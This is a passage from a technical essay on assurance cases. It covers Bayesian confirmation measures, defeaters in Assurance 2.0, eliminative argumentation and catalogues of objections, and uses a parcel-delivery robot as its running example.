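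In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind an argument, whether favourable or not. If the robot failed a second set of trials, the weight in Keynes's sense would increase, because the assessors would know more. In Assurance 2.0, "weight" means strength of support, so the failure would have negative weight.

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Alan Turing used the ratio for codebreaking in 1940 or 1941. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) is a first-hand account by Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. Turing named the unit a "ban" because the codebreakers entered weights of evidence on sheets printed in the town of Banbury. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, and Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in weight that people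 can perceive intuitively. In this example, the likelihood ratio for the bench trials is 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, which gives a weight of 6.8 decibans.

The unit is convenient because weights can be added. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the rule that the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Without logarithms, the rule is to multiply the initial odds by the likelihood ratio. The robot's assessors started with odds of 1, so they finish with odds of 4.75, or a probability of 4.75 / 5.75, about 0.83. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure depends on the same ratio, so it always ranks evidence in the same order as Good's, but on a scale from −1 to 1.

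Bloomfield and Rushby note that people generally find it easier to judge how likely an observation would be if a claim were true than how likely the claim is given the observation. Keynes's measure can also be written using the easier judgement, as log [P(E given C) / P(E)]. By Bayes' theorem, this equals the first form. Here 0.95 / 0.575 and 0.826 / 0.5 are both about 1.65. Assessors can therefore estimate each pair of probabilities separately, and if the results differ, at least one estimate is wrong.

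Good's measure allows the same kind of check, because it also equals the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial odds. Judging its two likelihoods makes assessors consider how the evidence might have arisen if the claim were false. This can help against confirmation bias, since people who believe in their system may not think to ask. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also says it is useful for experts to consider several measures, because each gives a different perspective.

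### Surprising and diverse evidence

The robot's assessors now give the claim a probability of 0.83, or odds of 4.75, and have time for one more piece of work. They could calculate the longest time that any path through the code can take. Suppose that, whatever happened in the trials, this analysis would give a clean result with probability 0.9 if the software is prompt and 0.1 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a clean result would raise the odds to 42.75 and the probability to about 0.98.

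They could instead repeat almost the same bench trials. Prompt software would again pass with probability 0.95, but faulty software that passed the first time would probably pass again for the same reason, say with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.19, so a second pass would raise the odds to 5.64 and the probability to about 0.85. The repeat would add less than one deciban of evidence, compared with 9.5 from the analysis.

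Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule by writing the joint probability of the claim and two items of evidence, E₁ and E₂, in two ways:

P(C given E₁ and E₂) × P(E₂ given E₁) × P(E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) × P(C given E₁) × P(E₁)

Cancelling P(E₁) and rearranging gives

P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second item raises the probability of the claim. The right side is large when the second item would be surprising given only the first, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. After the first trials, the assessors would assign a probability of 0.76 to a clean timing analysis and 0.92 to a successful repeat. The repeat can't raise their confidence much because they already expect it to succeed.

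Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise engineers to look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, and for further evidence of a different kind. After successful tests, for example, they suggest static analysis, which examines the code without running it. People also seem to prefer varied evidence in everyday reasoning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a gene in tigers and elephants is better evidence that all mammals have it than finding it in tigers and lions, and most people in experiments, including children, agreed.

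Two methods that look different can still miss the same fault. Suppose the bench trials and the timing analysis both assume that no other program delays the stop software. If that assumption is wrong, faulty software could pass both. If the chance that faulty software passes the analysis after passing the trials were 0.5 instead of 0.1, a clean result would raise the probability only to about 0.90. Assessors therefore have to judge diversity by the faults that each method could miss. When items of evidence depend on one another in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of dependencies from which software can calculate the probabilities.

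### Black ravens and white shoes

Bloomfield and Rushby take a practical rule from the philosopher Jean Nicod that claims about a class of objects need evidence about those objects. Only ravens, for example, count as evidence that all ravens are black. The rule avoids a paradox that another philosopher, Carl Hempel, showed would arise if every example of a general claim supported it. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white shoe is an example of the second statement, so it would count as evidence that all ravens are black.

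A black raven can be evidence against the claim that all ravens are black. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, gives an example using crows, which Bloomfield and Rushby retell with ravens. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no ravens of any other color, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is strong evidence that we live there and that not all ravens are black.

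Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, objected that the conclusion depends on the added information about the two worlds. He thought the report of a black raven, taken alone, must support the claim. This may rescue his principle, but it does little to help engineers, who always have background information about their system and have to use it. The method of selection also matters. If we deliberately pick a raven and then check its colour, finding that it is black supports the claim in Good's example, because that result is certain if all ravens are black and slightly less than certain otherwise.

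Something similar can happen with a list of repaired faults. A developer claims that every fault in a program is fixed, and shows a reviewer 1,000 faults that the team found and repaired. Each repaired fault is an example of the claim. But a badly written program is more likely to produce such a long list, and also to contain faults that nobody has found. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assessors should consider other explanations for the evidence and, if necessary, collect more evidence to rule them out. In Good's example, we could look at more birds to find out how common ravens are.

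### Claims that combine several things

Evidence can also support a combined claim without supporting all its parts. In a well-known psychology experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, but it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

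In an assurance case, somebody may accept a combined claim because the evidence fits it well, even though the evidence doesn't support every part. The description of Linda fits the claim that she is a bank teller and a feminist. That claim implies that she works outside the home, but nothing in the description supports this. Bloomfield and Rushby give a starker example with playing cards. Learning that a card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, which entails that it is red, but an ace is no more likely to be red than any other card. They therefore require evidence for every part of a combined claim, and recommend applying measures of evidential support to the useful claim, which here is that the card is red.

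The card also shows that a high confirmation measure does not by itself justify accepting a claim. Learning that the card is an ace raises the probability of the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. Keynes's measure is then 1.1, five times its value for the robot's bench trials, although the claim is still probably false. Assessors need both a large increase in probability and a high final probability. Bloomfield and Rushby describe acceptance as the weight of evidence crossing a threshold, and use P(C given E) as a measure of confidence only later, when carrying probabilities up the argument. It would be safer to also consider P(C given E) when deciding whether to accept the evidence.

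### Objections to the measures

One objection is that the measures disagree. Good compares a rise in probability from 1/2 to 3/4 with a rise from 3/4 to 1. Eells's measure gives 0.25 for both, even though the second ends in certainty. Keynes's measure is higher for the first, at 0.18 against 0.12. Good's measure gives 0.48 for the first and is infinite for the second.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the measures can rank cases differently. They exclude some measures, such as one by Rudolf Carnap that irrelevant evidence can distort. Adding the result of a coin toss to the robot's test results would halve Carnap's measure. They argue that engineers want strong support, and that the remaining measures are likely to agree when support is strong.

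This reply doesn't work well for Keynes's measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for its consistency check. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the measure cannot exceed 0.30 for a claim that starts at 0.5, or 0.05 for one that starts at 0.9. In one of their examples, an expert is neutral about a claim (0.5) and becomes confident (0.9) on seeing the evidence. Keynes's measure is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", although it is close to the maximum of 0.30. Good's measure for this change is 9.5 decibans, the same as for the robot's timing analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some consensus among philosophers that Keynes's ratio faces compelling objections as a measure of relevance. If a team sets a fixed threshold, Good's measure seems the better choice, and comparing its two forms can provide the consistency check.

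Another objection is that the inputs are subjective. The hardest to judge is usually P(E given not C), because a claim can be false in many ways. The bench trials might catch nearly all slow software but miss a fault that appears only after a week of continuous use, so the figure of 0.2 depends on how likely each kind of fault is. If that figure were 0.05, the trials would raise the probability of the claim to 0.95, and if it were 0.5, only to 0.66. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of weighing valuable as an exercise but its outputs "not directly useful".

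Bloomfield and Rushby mostly agree that the numbers are unreliable, and do not want a numerical score to be a rigid criterion. Assessors may use words from "certain" to "very surprised", which software can convert into representative numbers, or may just think through the questions behind the measures. Bloomfield and Rushby see exact numbers as useful mainly in "what if" experiments like the one above, which train people's judgement and show which inputs matter most.

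Another objection is that people are bad at judging probabilities, as the Linda experiment seems to show. A second standard example is a disease that affects 1% of people, with a test that detects every case but also gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but people's answers average 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research suggesting that in both examples people are judging how much the evidence supports the claim, rather than how probable the claim is. Linda's description does support the claim that she is a feminist, and a positive test is good evidence of disease. On this view, confirmation measures match a natural human ability.

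But if people give a measure of support when asked for a probability, their answers are the wrong inputs for the formulas. In the disease example, someone who answers 85% would get 1.9 for the first form of Keynes's measure, when the correct value is 0.96. Comparing the two forms could expose the error if the person judges the second pair of probabilities correctly. The research therefore supports using the measures qualitatively more than it supports calculating them from people's estimates.

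Bloomfield and Rushby's qualitative advice is sensible, because the most useful part of the method is asking whether the same evidence could easily have appeared if the claim were false. This question alone would have exposed the weakness of repeating the bench trials. But they support the advice with arguments and examples, not with trials showing that assessors who follow it make better decisions. They also don't say how much weight is enough, and instead suggest that teams find a threshold through numerical experiments. Two competent teams could therefore set different thresholds and reach opposite decisions about the same test results.

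## How doubts are recorded, tested and resolved

In Assurance 2.0, reviewers who think a team has accepted weak evidence or a bad argument step attach their objection to the argument as a defeater. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to investigate defeaters and how an unresolved one affects the rest of the case.

Many objections start out vague. A reviewer of the parcel robot's case might attach "I think there is something wrong here" to the claim that the brakes slow the robot by at least 1.5 metres per second every second. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a doubt, a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. The braking claim immediately stops counting as supported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. The case is "open", and the developers cannot finish it until they deal with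 the doubt.

The developers first make the doubt specific. If the reviewer was thinking of autumn, for example, the doubt might become "on wet leaves, the brakes slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second". The developers can then give this defeater its own subcase, with skid tests as evidence.

If the tests confirm the objection, the defeater is "sustained" and the system or the argument has to change. With the weaker braking, the robot takes 1.7 seconds and about 1.4 metres to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it covers 2.55 metres. The total is almost 4 metres, but only 3 are available. Limiting the robot to 1 metre per second on wet paths would reduce the total to 2.5 metres, but the developers would have to revise the calculation and show that the limit works. Sometimes only the argument has to change. For instance, if a defeater reveals a shared assumption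 that was never written down, the authors can add it and the evidence for it.

If the tests instead show normal braking on wet leaves, the developers have refuted the defeater and the original claim stands. They can also accept a defeater they cannot eliminate as a residual doubt if they judge its risk small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to withstand two faults, which could always encounter a third.

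Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping resolved defeaters as commentary, so that later reviewers with the same doubt can find the answer. After a repair, however, the objection is to a version of the case that no longer exists, so the case's authors should explain the original problem and its solution, or rewrite the subcase to show why the objection fails against the new version. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, covering the reason for it, the assumptions behind it and its severity. The reasons matter most when somebody dismisses a defeater, because reviewers must be able to check that decision.

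Not everyone thinks evaluators should see these exchanges. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide the defeaters.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

The philosopher John Pollock, who published on defeaters from 1967, distinguished two kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the grounds support it. For example, if a red light is shining on a ball that looks red, the ball may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

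Engineers also use a third kind, the undermining defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence. In *Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein illustrate all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a young bird of a species that flies, that undercuts the step from "bird" to "can fly". If Tweety is a bat, that undermines the premise that Tweety is a bird, although Tweety can still fly.

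The objection about wet leaves is a rebutting defeater because, if it is true, the braking claim is false. An undercutting defeater for the robot's bench trials might be that engineers restarted the controller before each trial, whereas in service it runs for days. The stop software might still respond promptly after a week, but the trials would not be a good reason to think so. An undermining defeater might be that the logging program discarded any trial in which the brake command took longer than a second. The log would then be an unreliable record of the trials.

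Assurance 2.0 handles all three kinds of defeater in the same way. A defeater can point to any part of the argument, and the assurance-case software only has to determine which claim or defeater it affects. A defeater that points to a claim or to another defeater affects it directly, while one that points to an argument step or an item of evidence affects the parent claim. The logging objection therefore affects the claim about what happened in the 2,000 trials, and the restarting objection affects the claim that the software is prompt. Distinguishing between the kinds is more useful for thinking of objections than for handling them.

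### True, false and unsupported

A case without defeaters needs only two values for its claims, true and unsupported. People usually try to show that a defeater is wrong, so Bloomfield and colleagues add a third value, false. The table gives their rules for working out values from the bottom of the tree up. An exact defeater states the negation of the claim it targets, and all other defeaters are exploratory.

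| Part of the argument | Resulting value |
|---|---|
| Claim with nothing below it | Unsupported, unless its authors have marked and justified it as an assumption, which makes it true. |
| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt | False, so it has no effect. |
| Separate subcase | The value of the subcase's own top claim, or unsupported if it has none yet. |
| Evidence incorporation | The measured claim is true if the evidence is present, and otherwise unsupported. |
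| Substitution from a measured claim to a useful claim | If the measured claim and side-claim are true, the useful claim is true when the evidence strongly supports it, false when the evidence strongly contradicts it, and unsupported when the evidence is weak. Otherwise it is unsupported. |
| Other argument steps | The parent claim is true if all the subclaims and the side-claim are true, and otherwise unsupported. |
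| Exploratory defeater | If the defeater is false, it has no effect. If it is true or unsupported, the affected claim is unsupported, whatever else supports it. |
| Exact defeater | If the defeater is true, its target is false, and the reverse. If the defeater is unsupported, so is its target. |

The software treats every written justification as convincing until somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick a box at each step, because a defeater can record why a reviewer rejected the step. The drawback is that a step nobody has read gets the same value as one that several reviewers have approved.

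A sustained exploratory defeater makes its target unsupported rather than false, because the objection can be true without the target being false. Suppose the developers confirm that engineers restarted the controller before every trial. The software may still be prompt, so it would be a mistake to call that claim false. The wet leaves, however, do make the braking claim false. The assurance software can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't interpret the English sentences in the claims, so it treats both claims as unsupported, which is safe in either case.

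A claim can be unsupported because a defeater, or objection to it, is true or because nobody has finished investigating the defeater. Readers can tell which by checking the defeater's value. If it is unsupported, the defeater's own subcase needs more work. If it is true, the main argument and possibly the system need to change.

Evidence, like defeaters, can introduce the value "false" into an argument. Suppose the stop software sent the brake command within 0.15 seconds in 1,999 of the 2,000 trials but took 0.17 seconds in the other. The measured claim is true because it reports exactly this, but the useful claim, that the software always sends the command within 0.15 seconds, is false. Bloomfield and colleagues call such a result counter-evidence.

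The next claim up is that the controller engages the brakes within 0.2 seconds of detection. If the subclaim or side-claim of a deductive step is false, the step gives no information about its parent claim, so the claim about the controller is unsupported, but not refuted. The side-claim here allows the brakes up to 0.05 seconds to engage after the command. If they take only 0.02 seconds, then even the slow trial took 0.19 seconds in total, and the claim about the controller may well be true. Concluding that it is false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring ¬A ⊃ ¬B from A ⊃ B, where ¬ means "not".

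As an exception, passing "false" upward would be legitimate when the subclaims are equivalent to the parent claim, so that each implies the other. But the software cannot detect equivalent claims, so authors have to use an exact defeater instead.

The rules also don't pass doubt downward. One argument for doing so is that if reviewers reject the robot's definition of "safe" near the top of the case, everything below may be supporting the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that no calculation can determine which parts of a case need repair, and that passing doubt upward is enough to direct people's attention.

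Under these strict rules, even one trivial doubt leaves the top claim unsupported until somebody deals with it. *Certus* (2025), which describes a language for assessing confidence in assurance cases, instead treats the credibility of a defeater as a matter of degree, so a weak objection only lowers confidence in the claim. The stricter approach makes it harder for developers to ignore an objection, but it also lets any reviewer temporarily block the top claim by raising one.

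### Defeating a defeater

Suppose a reviewer notices that the robot sometimes downloads a new map while driving, and that no bench trial included a download. The reviewer attaches the defeater "downloading a map delays the stop software" to the side-claim that the trials covered every condition that affects the delay. The stop software has its own processor and memory, so the developers reply with an exact defeater, "downloading a map does not delay the stop software", and support it with design documents and tests. The table shows how the values change.

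| Stage | Developers' reply | Reviewer's objection | Side-claim about the trials | Claim that the software is prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | – | – | True | True |
| The reviewer objects | – | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The developers reply without evidence | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The developers add good evidence | True | False | True | True |

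Now suppose the reviewer had supported the objection with evidence that the command took 0.3 seconds in three stops during downloads. The developers find that these stops used an old prototype on which all the programs shared a processor. They attach an exploratory defeater to the reviewer's evidence and sustain it. The objection becomes unsupported, not false, because the developers have discredited the evidence for a delay without showing that there is none. The side-claim therefore remains unsupported too.

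Bloomfield and colleagues are not entirely clear about what happens when one defeater defeats another. When they introduce the idea, they write as if any good second defeater refutes the first, but under their own rules an exploratory one only leaves the first unsupported. Because a full refutation can be tedious, Bloomfield and Rushby also let people manually mark a defeater as addressed, with an explanation. That would probably be the practical solution in the prototype example.

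A reply also has to add something new. If a defeater only denies a claim and the reply only denies the defeater, the claim has no more support than before. The reply about downloads adds something because it identifies a specific cause of delay, for which the developers can collect evidence.

Bloomfield and colleagues give their own example of a reply that answers only part of an objection. An electrician has installed a light, and the top claim of the case is that it works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all OK. A defeater records the objection that these claims are not enough, because any of the parts might work now and fail soon. The developers reply with an exact defeater, supported by evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED. This refutes the worry about the bulb, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so both the main objection and the top claim remain unsupported.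 The investigation shows that future failure is a reasonable concern, and Bloomfield and colleagues revise the case to say how long the light should last.

### Exact defeaters and counter-cases

Assurance 2.0 uses exact defeaters to express negation, which none of its five kinds of argument step can do. An exact defeater points directly at a claim or another defeater that has no subcase of its own, and the target takes the opposite of the exact defeater's value. If the target has a subcase, the software ignores that subcase while the exact defeater is attached.

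The software cannot check whether one English sentence is the exact negation of another, so the author has to declare this by selecting an option, and a mistake can be dangerous. Suppose an author targets "the robot injures nobody" with the defeater "the robot injures somebody in a collision" and marks it as exact. If the developers then show that the robot never injures anyone in a collision, the software will assess the original claim as true, even though a battery fire could still hurt somebody.

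Exact defeaters also let people build a counter-case, an argument for the opposite of a claim. If developers struggle to show that the stop software is prompt, they may learn more by trying to show that it isn't. Reviewers can do the same when another team's argument doesn't persuade them. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish establishing the opposite claim from refuting the original one. Classical logic treats these as equivalent, but Assurance 2.0 has few ways to show directly that a claim is false, so a counter-case usually has to establish the opposite claim.

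### Eliminative argumentation

Some engineers build the whole assurance case by raising objections and refuting them. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues adapted this idea to assurance, in a method now called eliminative argumentation. In their view, a successful test matters only because it removes a reason for doubt.

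One example is a keypad for entering settings into a medical device. The claim is that the key markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is that a design review found no ambiguities and the logs show no user errors. There are six reasons this evidence might not be enough. The review might have covered an old design or followed a poor process. The logs might be inaccurate, or there might have been too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions. The developers have eliminated the first four doubts, but those about users and conditions remain.

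Goodenough and colleagues write the confidence in this claim as 4|6, read as "four out of six". It is not a fraction or a probability that the claim is true. Splitting one doubt into two is enough to change the total, and they say they are mainly interested in which doubts remain. They stop adding doubts when no others seem credible, which is close to the stopping rule in Assurance 2.0.

Bloomfield and colleagues treat eliminative argumentation as an attempt to refute one negative claim, such as "the system is unsafe". This is simpler than the keypad example, where doubts apply to individual claims, evidence and inferences. In Assurance 2.0, the author attaches "the system is unsafe" as an exact defeater to "the system is safe", lists the ways the system could be unsafe, and refutes each one.

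Any one of these ways would make the system unsafe, so Assurance 2.0 has a second form of decomposition, in which the parent claim is true if the side-claim and at least one subclaim are true. For example, "the light is faulty" follows if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against using this form in most positive arguments. If a system has two redundant parts and needs only one, an author might show only that it is safe when part A works. The argument also has to cover the cases where only part B works and where both work and might interfere with each other.

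Under the rule for this form, the parent claim is unsupported unless at least one subclaim is true. So if the developers refute all three faults in the light, "the light is faulty" becomes unsupported rather than false. The light's top claim is then unsupported too, although Bloomfield and colleagues present this argument as one that provides assurance. Their rules need an addition that makes the parent claim false when every subclaim is false and the list of faults is complete. When they published the rules in May 2024, their software did not yet support refutation.

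The addition would depend on this premise:

light faulty ⊃ (bulb faulty ∨ switch faulty ∨ wiring faulty)

where ∨ means "or". This is logically equivalent to saying that if the bulb, switch and wiring are all OK, then the light is OK, which is the step that the positive argument uses. Eliminative argumentation therefore doesn't avoid the need for a complete list. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, accept that listing doubts is not enough to prevent confirmation bias. It replaces the question of whether the subclaims support the top claim with the question of whether anyone has missed a doubt, and that needs an argument too.

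Bloomfield and Rushby allow eliminative arguments but prefer positive ones, because they would rather show that a system is safe than that it is not unsafe. These are equivalent in classical logic. In intuitionistic logic, which is stricter and requires a proof to construct its conclusion, refuting the negation of a claim does not prove the claim. They considered requiring intuitionistic reasoning but thought it would be too onerous. They also noticed that an ordinary argument over hazards doesn't fit it well. Since nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete, such an argument shows only that nobody knows of any circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

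This admission weakens their case for positive arguments, since one of the most important steps in many positive cases is already partly eliminative. Bloomfield and Rushby give a better reason in the Manifesto, where they ask for an explanation of why the system has its claimed properties. A positive argument has to provide this explanation, which a list of refuted objections may lack.

Supporters of eliminative argumentation think it changes how people look at their own system. BlackBerry QNX, a software company, used GSN and Bayesian networks in the assurance cases it wrote for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and used eliminative argumentation for the system's 2018 certification. The company thought the method made the case more honest, but this is its own impression, not a measured comparison.

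### Comparison with other ways of handling objections

Researchers in artificial intelligence have also studied how to reason with conflicting arguments. In abstract argumentation, introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, each argument is a point in a diagram, and arrows show which arguments attack which. One version labels an argument "in" if every argument attacking it is "out", "out" if at least one argument attacking it is "in", and "undecided" otherwise.

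The labelling rules and Assurance 2.0 give different results in the example of the old prototype. Under the labelling rules, the developers' attack on the reviewer's evidence is "in", so the reviewer's argument is "out" and the original argument is "in" again. In Assurance 2.0, the side-claim remains unsupported until somebody shows that downloads cause no delay. Assurance 2.0's stricter rule seems right for safety, because a badly supported warning may still be correct.

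Abstract argumentation can also determine which sets of arguments can be accepted together when some attack each other, for instance when two experts each reject the other's analysis. Assurance 2.0 does not need this, because people have to resolve such conflicts before they finish the case. Abstract argumentation ignores the contents of each argument, so it cannot show which claim or piece of evidence needs repair. Bloomfield and Rushby found no direct application for it.

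GSN's dialectic extension, which is for recording objections, is closer to Assurance 2.0. It represents a challenge as a special arrow that can point to a claim, an item of evidence or another arrow. A reviewer can therefore challenge the link between a goal and its stated context, for example, without challenging either of them. Assurance 2.0 has no direct equivalent, because its arrows only show which parts belong to the same argument step.

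GSN marks refuted elements with a large X and has no value for "unsupported". The GSN standard, as quoted by Bloomfield and colleagues, leaves the effect of a successful challenge on the rest of the argument as "a matter for expert judgement". It also lets authors choose whether to keep challenges in the finished case. In Assurance 2.0, people also judge whether an objection is relevant and whether the answer is good enough. But rules then determine which claims remain open, so a team cannot overlook the effect of an unresolved objection on the top claim.

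## How defeaters are found

The rules for handling defeaters apply only to objections that somebody has raised. A case that nobody has challenged can look the same as one that survived a hard search for objections, so an assessor needs to know how people searched.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters with hazard analysis, since a defeater is a conjecture about how an argument might go wrong, much as a hazard is a conjecture about how a system might. Engineers judge a hazard analysis by the track record and rationale of its method and by the team's diligence, not by the number of hazards it lists. Bloomfield and Rushby want this search judged the same way, because a team can inflate the count with objections that hardly differ. For example, the parcel robot's developers could object that its brakes are weak on wet leaves, on wet moss and on wet grass, answer all three with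 one set of skid tests, and report three resolved defeaters.

This standard is hard to apply because methods of finding defeaters have little track record so far. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that safety engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but often without writing the questions down. In the Manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby asked teams to search for defeaters systematically and document the search, as they do with hazards. In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues were still preparing a separate report on search methods, and later that year Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the question of how best to come up with defeaters "needs further evaluation".

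### Standard questions

Because Assurance 2.0 has only five blocks, Bloomfield and Rushby think it is feasible to list candidate defeaters for each one and apply the list, perhaps automatically, as a case grows. They don't give the list, but the side-claims suggest what it might contain. The table rephrases each block's side-claim as a question and gives an objection the question might prompt about the robot.

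| Block | Question | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | What did people mean by the vague claim that the precise one leaves out? | The robot can injure nobody and still block a fire exit. |
| Substitution | How do the two things differ, and could the difference matter? | The controller runs more slowly inside the hot, sealed robot than on the test bench. |
| Decomposition | What is missing from the list, and how could its items interact? | When the robot brakes hard, a parcel can slide off and hit someone. |
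| Calculation | Does the formula fit the real situation? | The scanner sits 0.2 metres behind the front bumper, so the available gap is 2.8 metres and the robot needs 2.85. |
| Evidence incorporation | Does the record show what its label suggests? | The log gives the time when the software queued the command, and the software sent it later. |

The questions show where to look, but answering them still requires knowledge of the system. Somebody asked "what is missing from the list?" will think of parcels only if they know that hard braking can shift a load.

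Standards can supply more specific objections. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a drone whose main safety argument does not follow a particular standard for unmanned aircraft. Its developers can go through the standard's objectives and add each one that the argument fails to meet as a defeater. They can finish this search, but they will find only problems that the standard's writers anticipated.

The philosopher Douglas Walton covered ordinary reasoning more widely, cataloguing about 30 common forms of argument, such as argument from analogy, and giving each its own critical questions. Argument from expert opinion has six, one of which is how credible the expert is. If the robot's developers relied on the site manager's word that nobody cycles on the paths, a reviewer could ask how the manager knows. Bloomfield and Rushby think of these questions as defeaters tailored to each form of argument.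 They looked through more than 1,000 articles from the journal *Argumentation* and found no mention of assurance or safety cases. Yuan and Kelly, however, have applied Walton's approach to safety arguments.

Reviewers can also check a case against a list of known fallacies. Greenwell and colleagues published one for safety arguments in 2006, dividing the fallacies into irrelevant reasons, unacceptable premises and insufficient evidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its 18 types with examples about small drones. One is the fallacy of composition, such as concluding that a flight will succeed because the battery is new. Another is pseudo-precision, such as calling a flight safe because gusts are forecast at 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18.

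Bloomfield and Rushby intend the strict form of Assurance 2.0 to exclude most such fallacies. It should help with the fallacy of composition, because the side-claim of a decomposition has to rule it out. It helps less with hasty generalisation, such as predicting the power needed for an eight-minute flight from two one-minute flights, because an author can misjudge the weight of evidence even in a well-formed argument.

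Fallacy labels can also mislead. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that past random events affect future ones, and the taxonomy's example is a claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. Those flights don't prove that the drone is safe, but they are some evidence, which a reviewer who simply applied the label would disregard.

### Defeaters from published cases

Gohar and colleagues, at Iowa State University, wanted a checklist that went beyond fallacies. They searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024, but many contained partial assurance cases and no defeaters. They were left with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on drones. Two researchers independently labeled each new kind of defeater, then merged overlapping labels and agreed on seven categories. The examples in the table all concern drones.

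| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air. |
| Contextual | The pilot miscalculates how long the mission will take. |
| Evidence validity | The tests used to set the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence. |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system. |
| Structural | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup. |
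| Adversarial | Somebody deliberately jams the communications. |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle. |

The researchers used a small sample of six arguments, which they attribute to the shortage of public safety cases. The defeaters are "real-world" because people wrote them in published arguments, but they may not have caused any accidents. A taxonomy drawn from accident reports might look different, and Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend consulting records of past system flaws.

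The uncertainty category also includes "unknown unknowns", such as an unforeseen phenomenon that makes the drone misidentify obstacles. A reviewer could raise that objection to almost any claim, and nobody could investigate it. Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of new objections. They left user studies for future work, so there is no evidence yet that reviewers find more defeaters with the taxonomy than without it.

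Several of the same researchers went on to develop *Defeater Cards*, published in June 2026. From 46 papers and their own experience they derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, which they turned into a form with six headings:

- What: the affected part of the case, a description of the objection and how it came to light.
- Why: the rationale, the underlying assumptions and the severity.
- Who: the expertise of the people who raised or reviewed it, and any automated tools they used.
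- When: the event that triggers the problem, how often it occurs and the stage of the system's life.
- Where: the component and operating conditions.
- How: the mitigation, its reliability and limits, and any remaining risk.

The "what" and "who" entries are the most useful for judging the search, because they show whether a team consulted incident reports or only its own members, and what expertise it lacked. The form also discourages empty objections, because a card has entries for how the failure would happen and what it would affect. The researchers found several such objections in the literature, defeaters that amounted to "unless it doesn't work".

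A completed card can still contain a gap. In one worked example, a drone combines radar, optical and radio data to detect other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, it may switch between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists radar clutter and sun glare among the causes of the disagreement. Its main mitigation is to keep the optical sensor from pointing too close to the sun, which doesn't address radar clutter.

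The researchers completed this card and one for a molecular program that carries out logical operations with DNA. They released 12 more cards covering seven systems, but have not yet tested the cards with other users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out or misclassifies objections to make its case look robust. To counter this, they suggest outside assessment and automated searches of failure records.

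### Experience with eliminative argumentation

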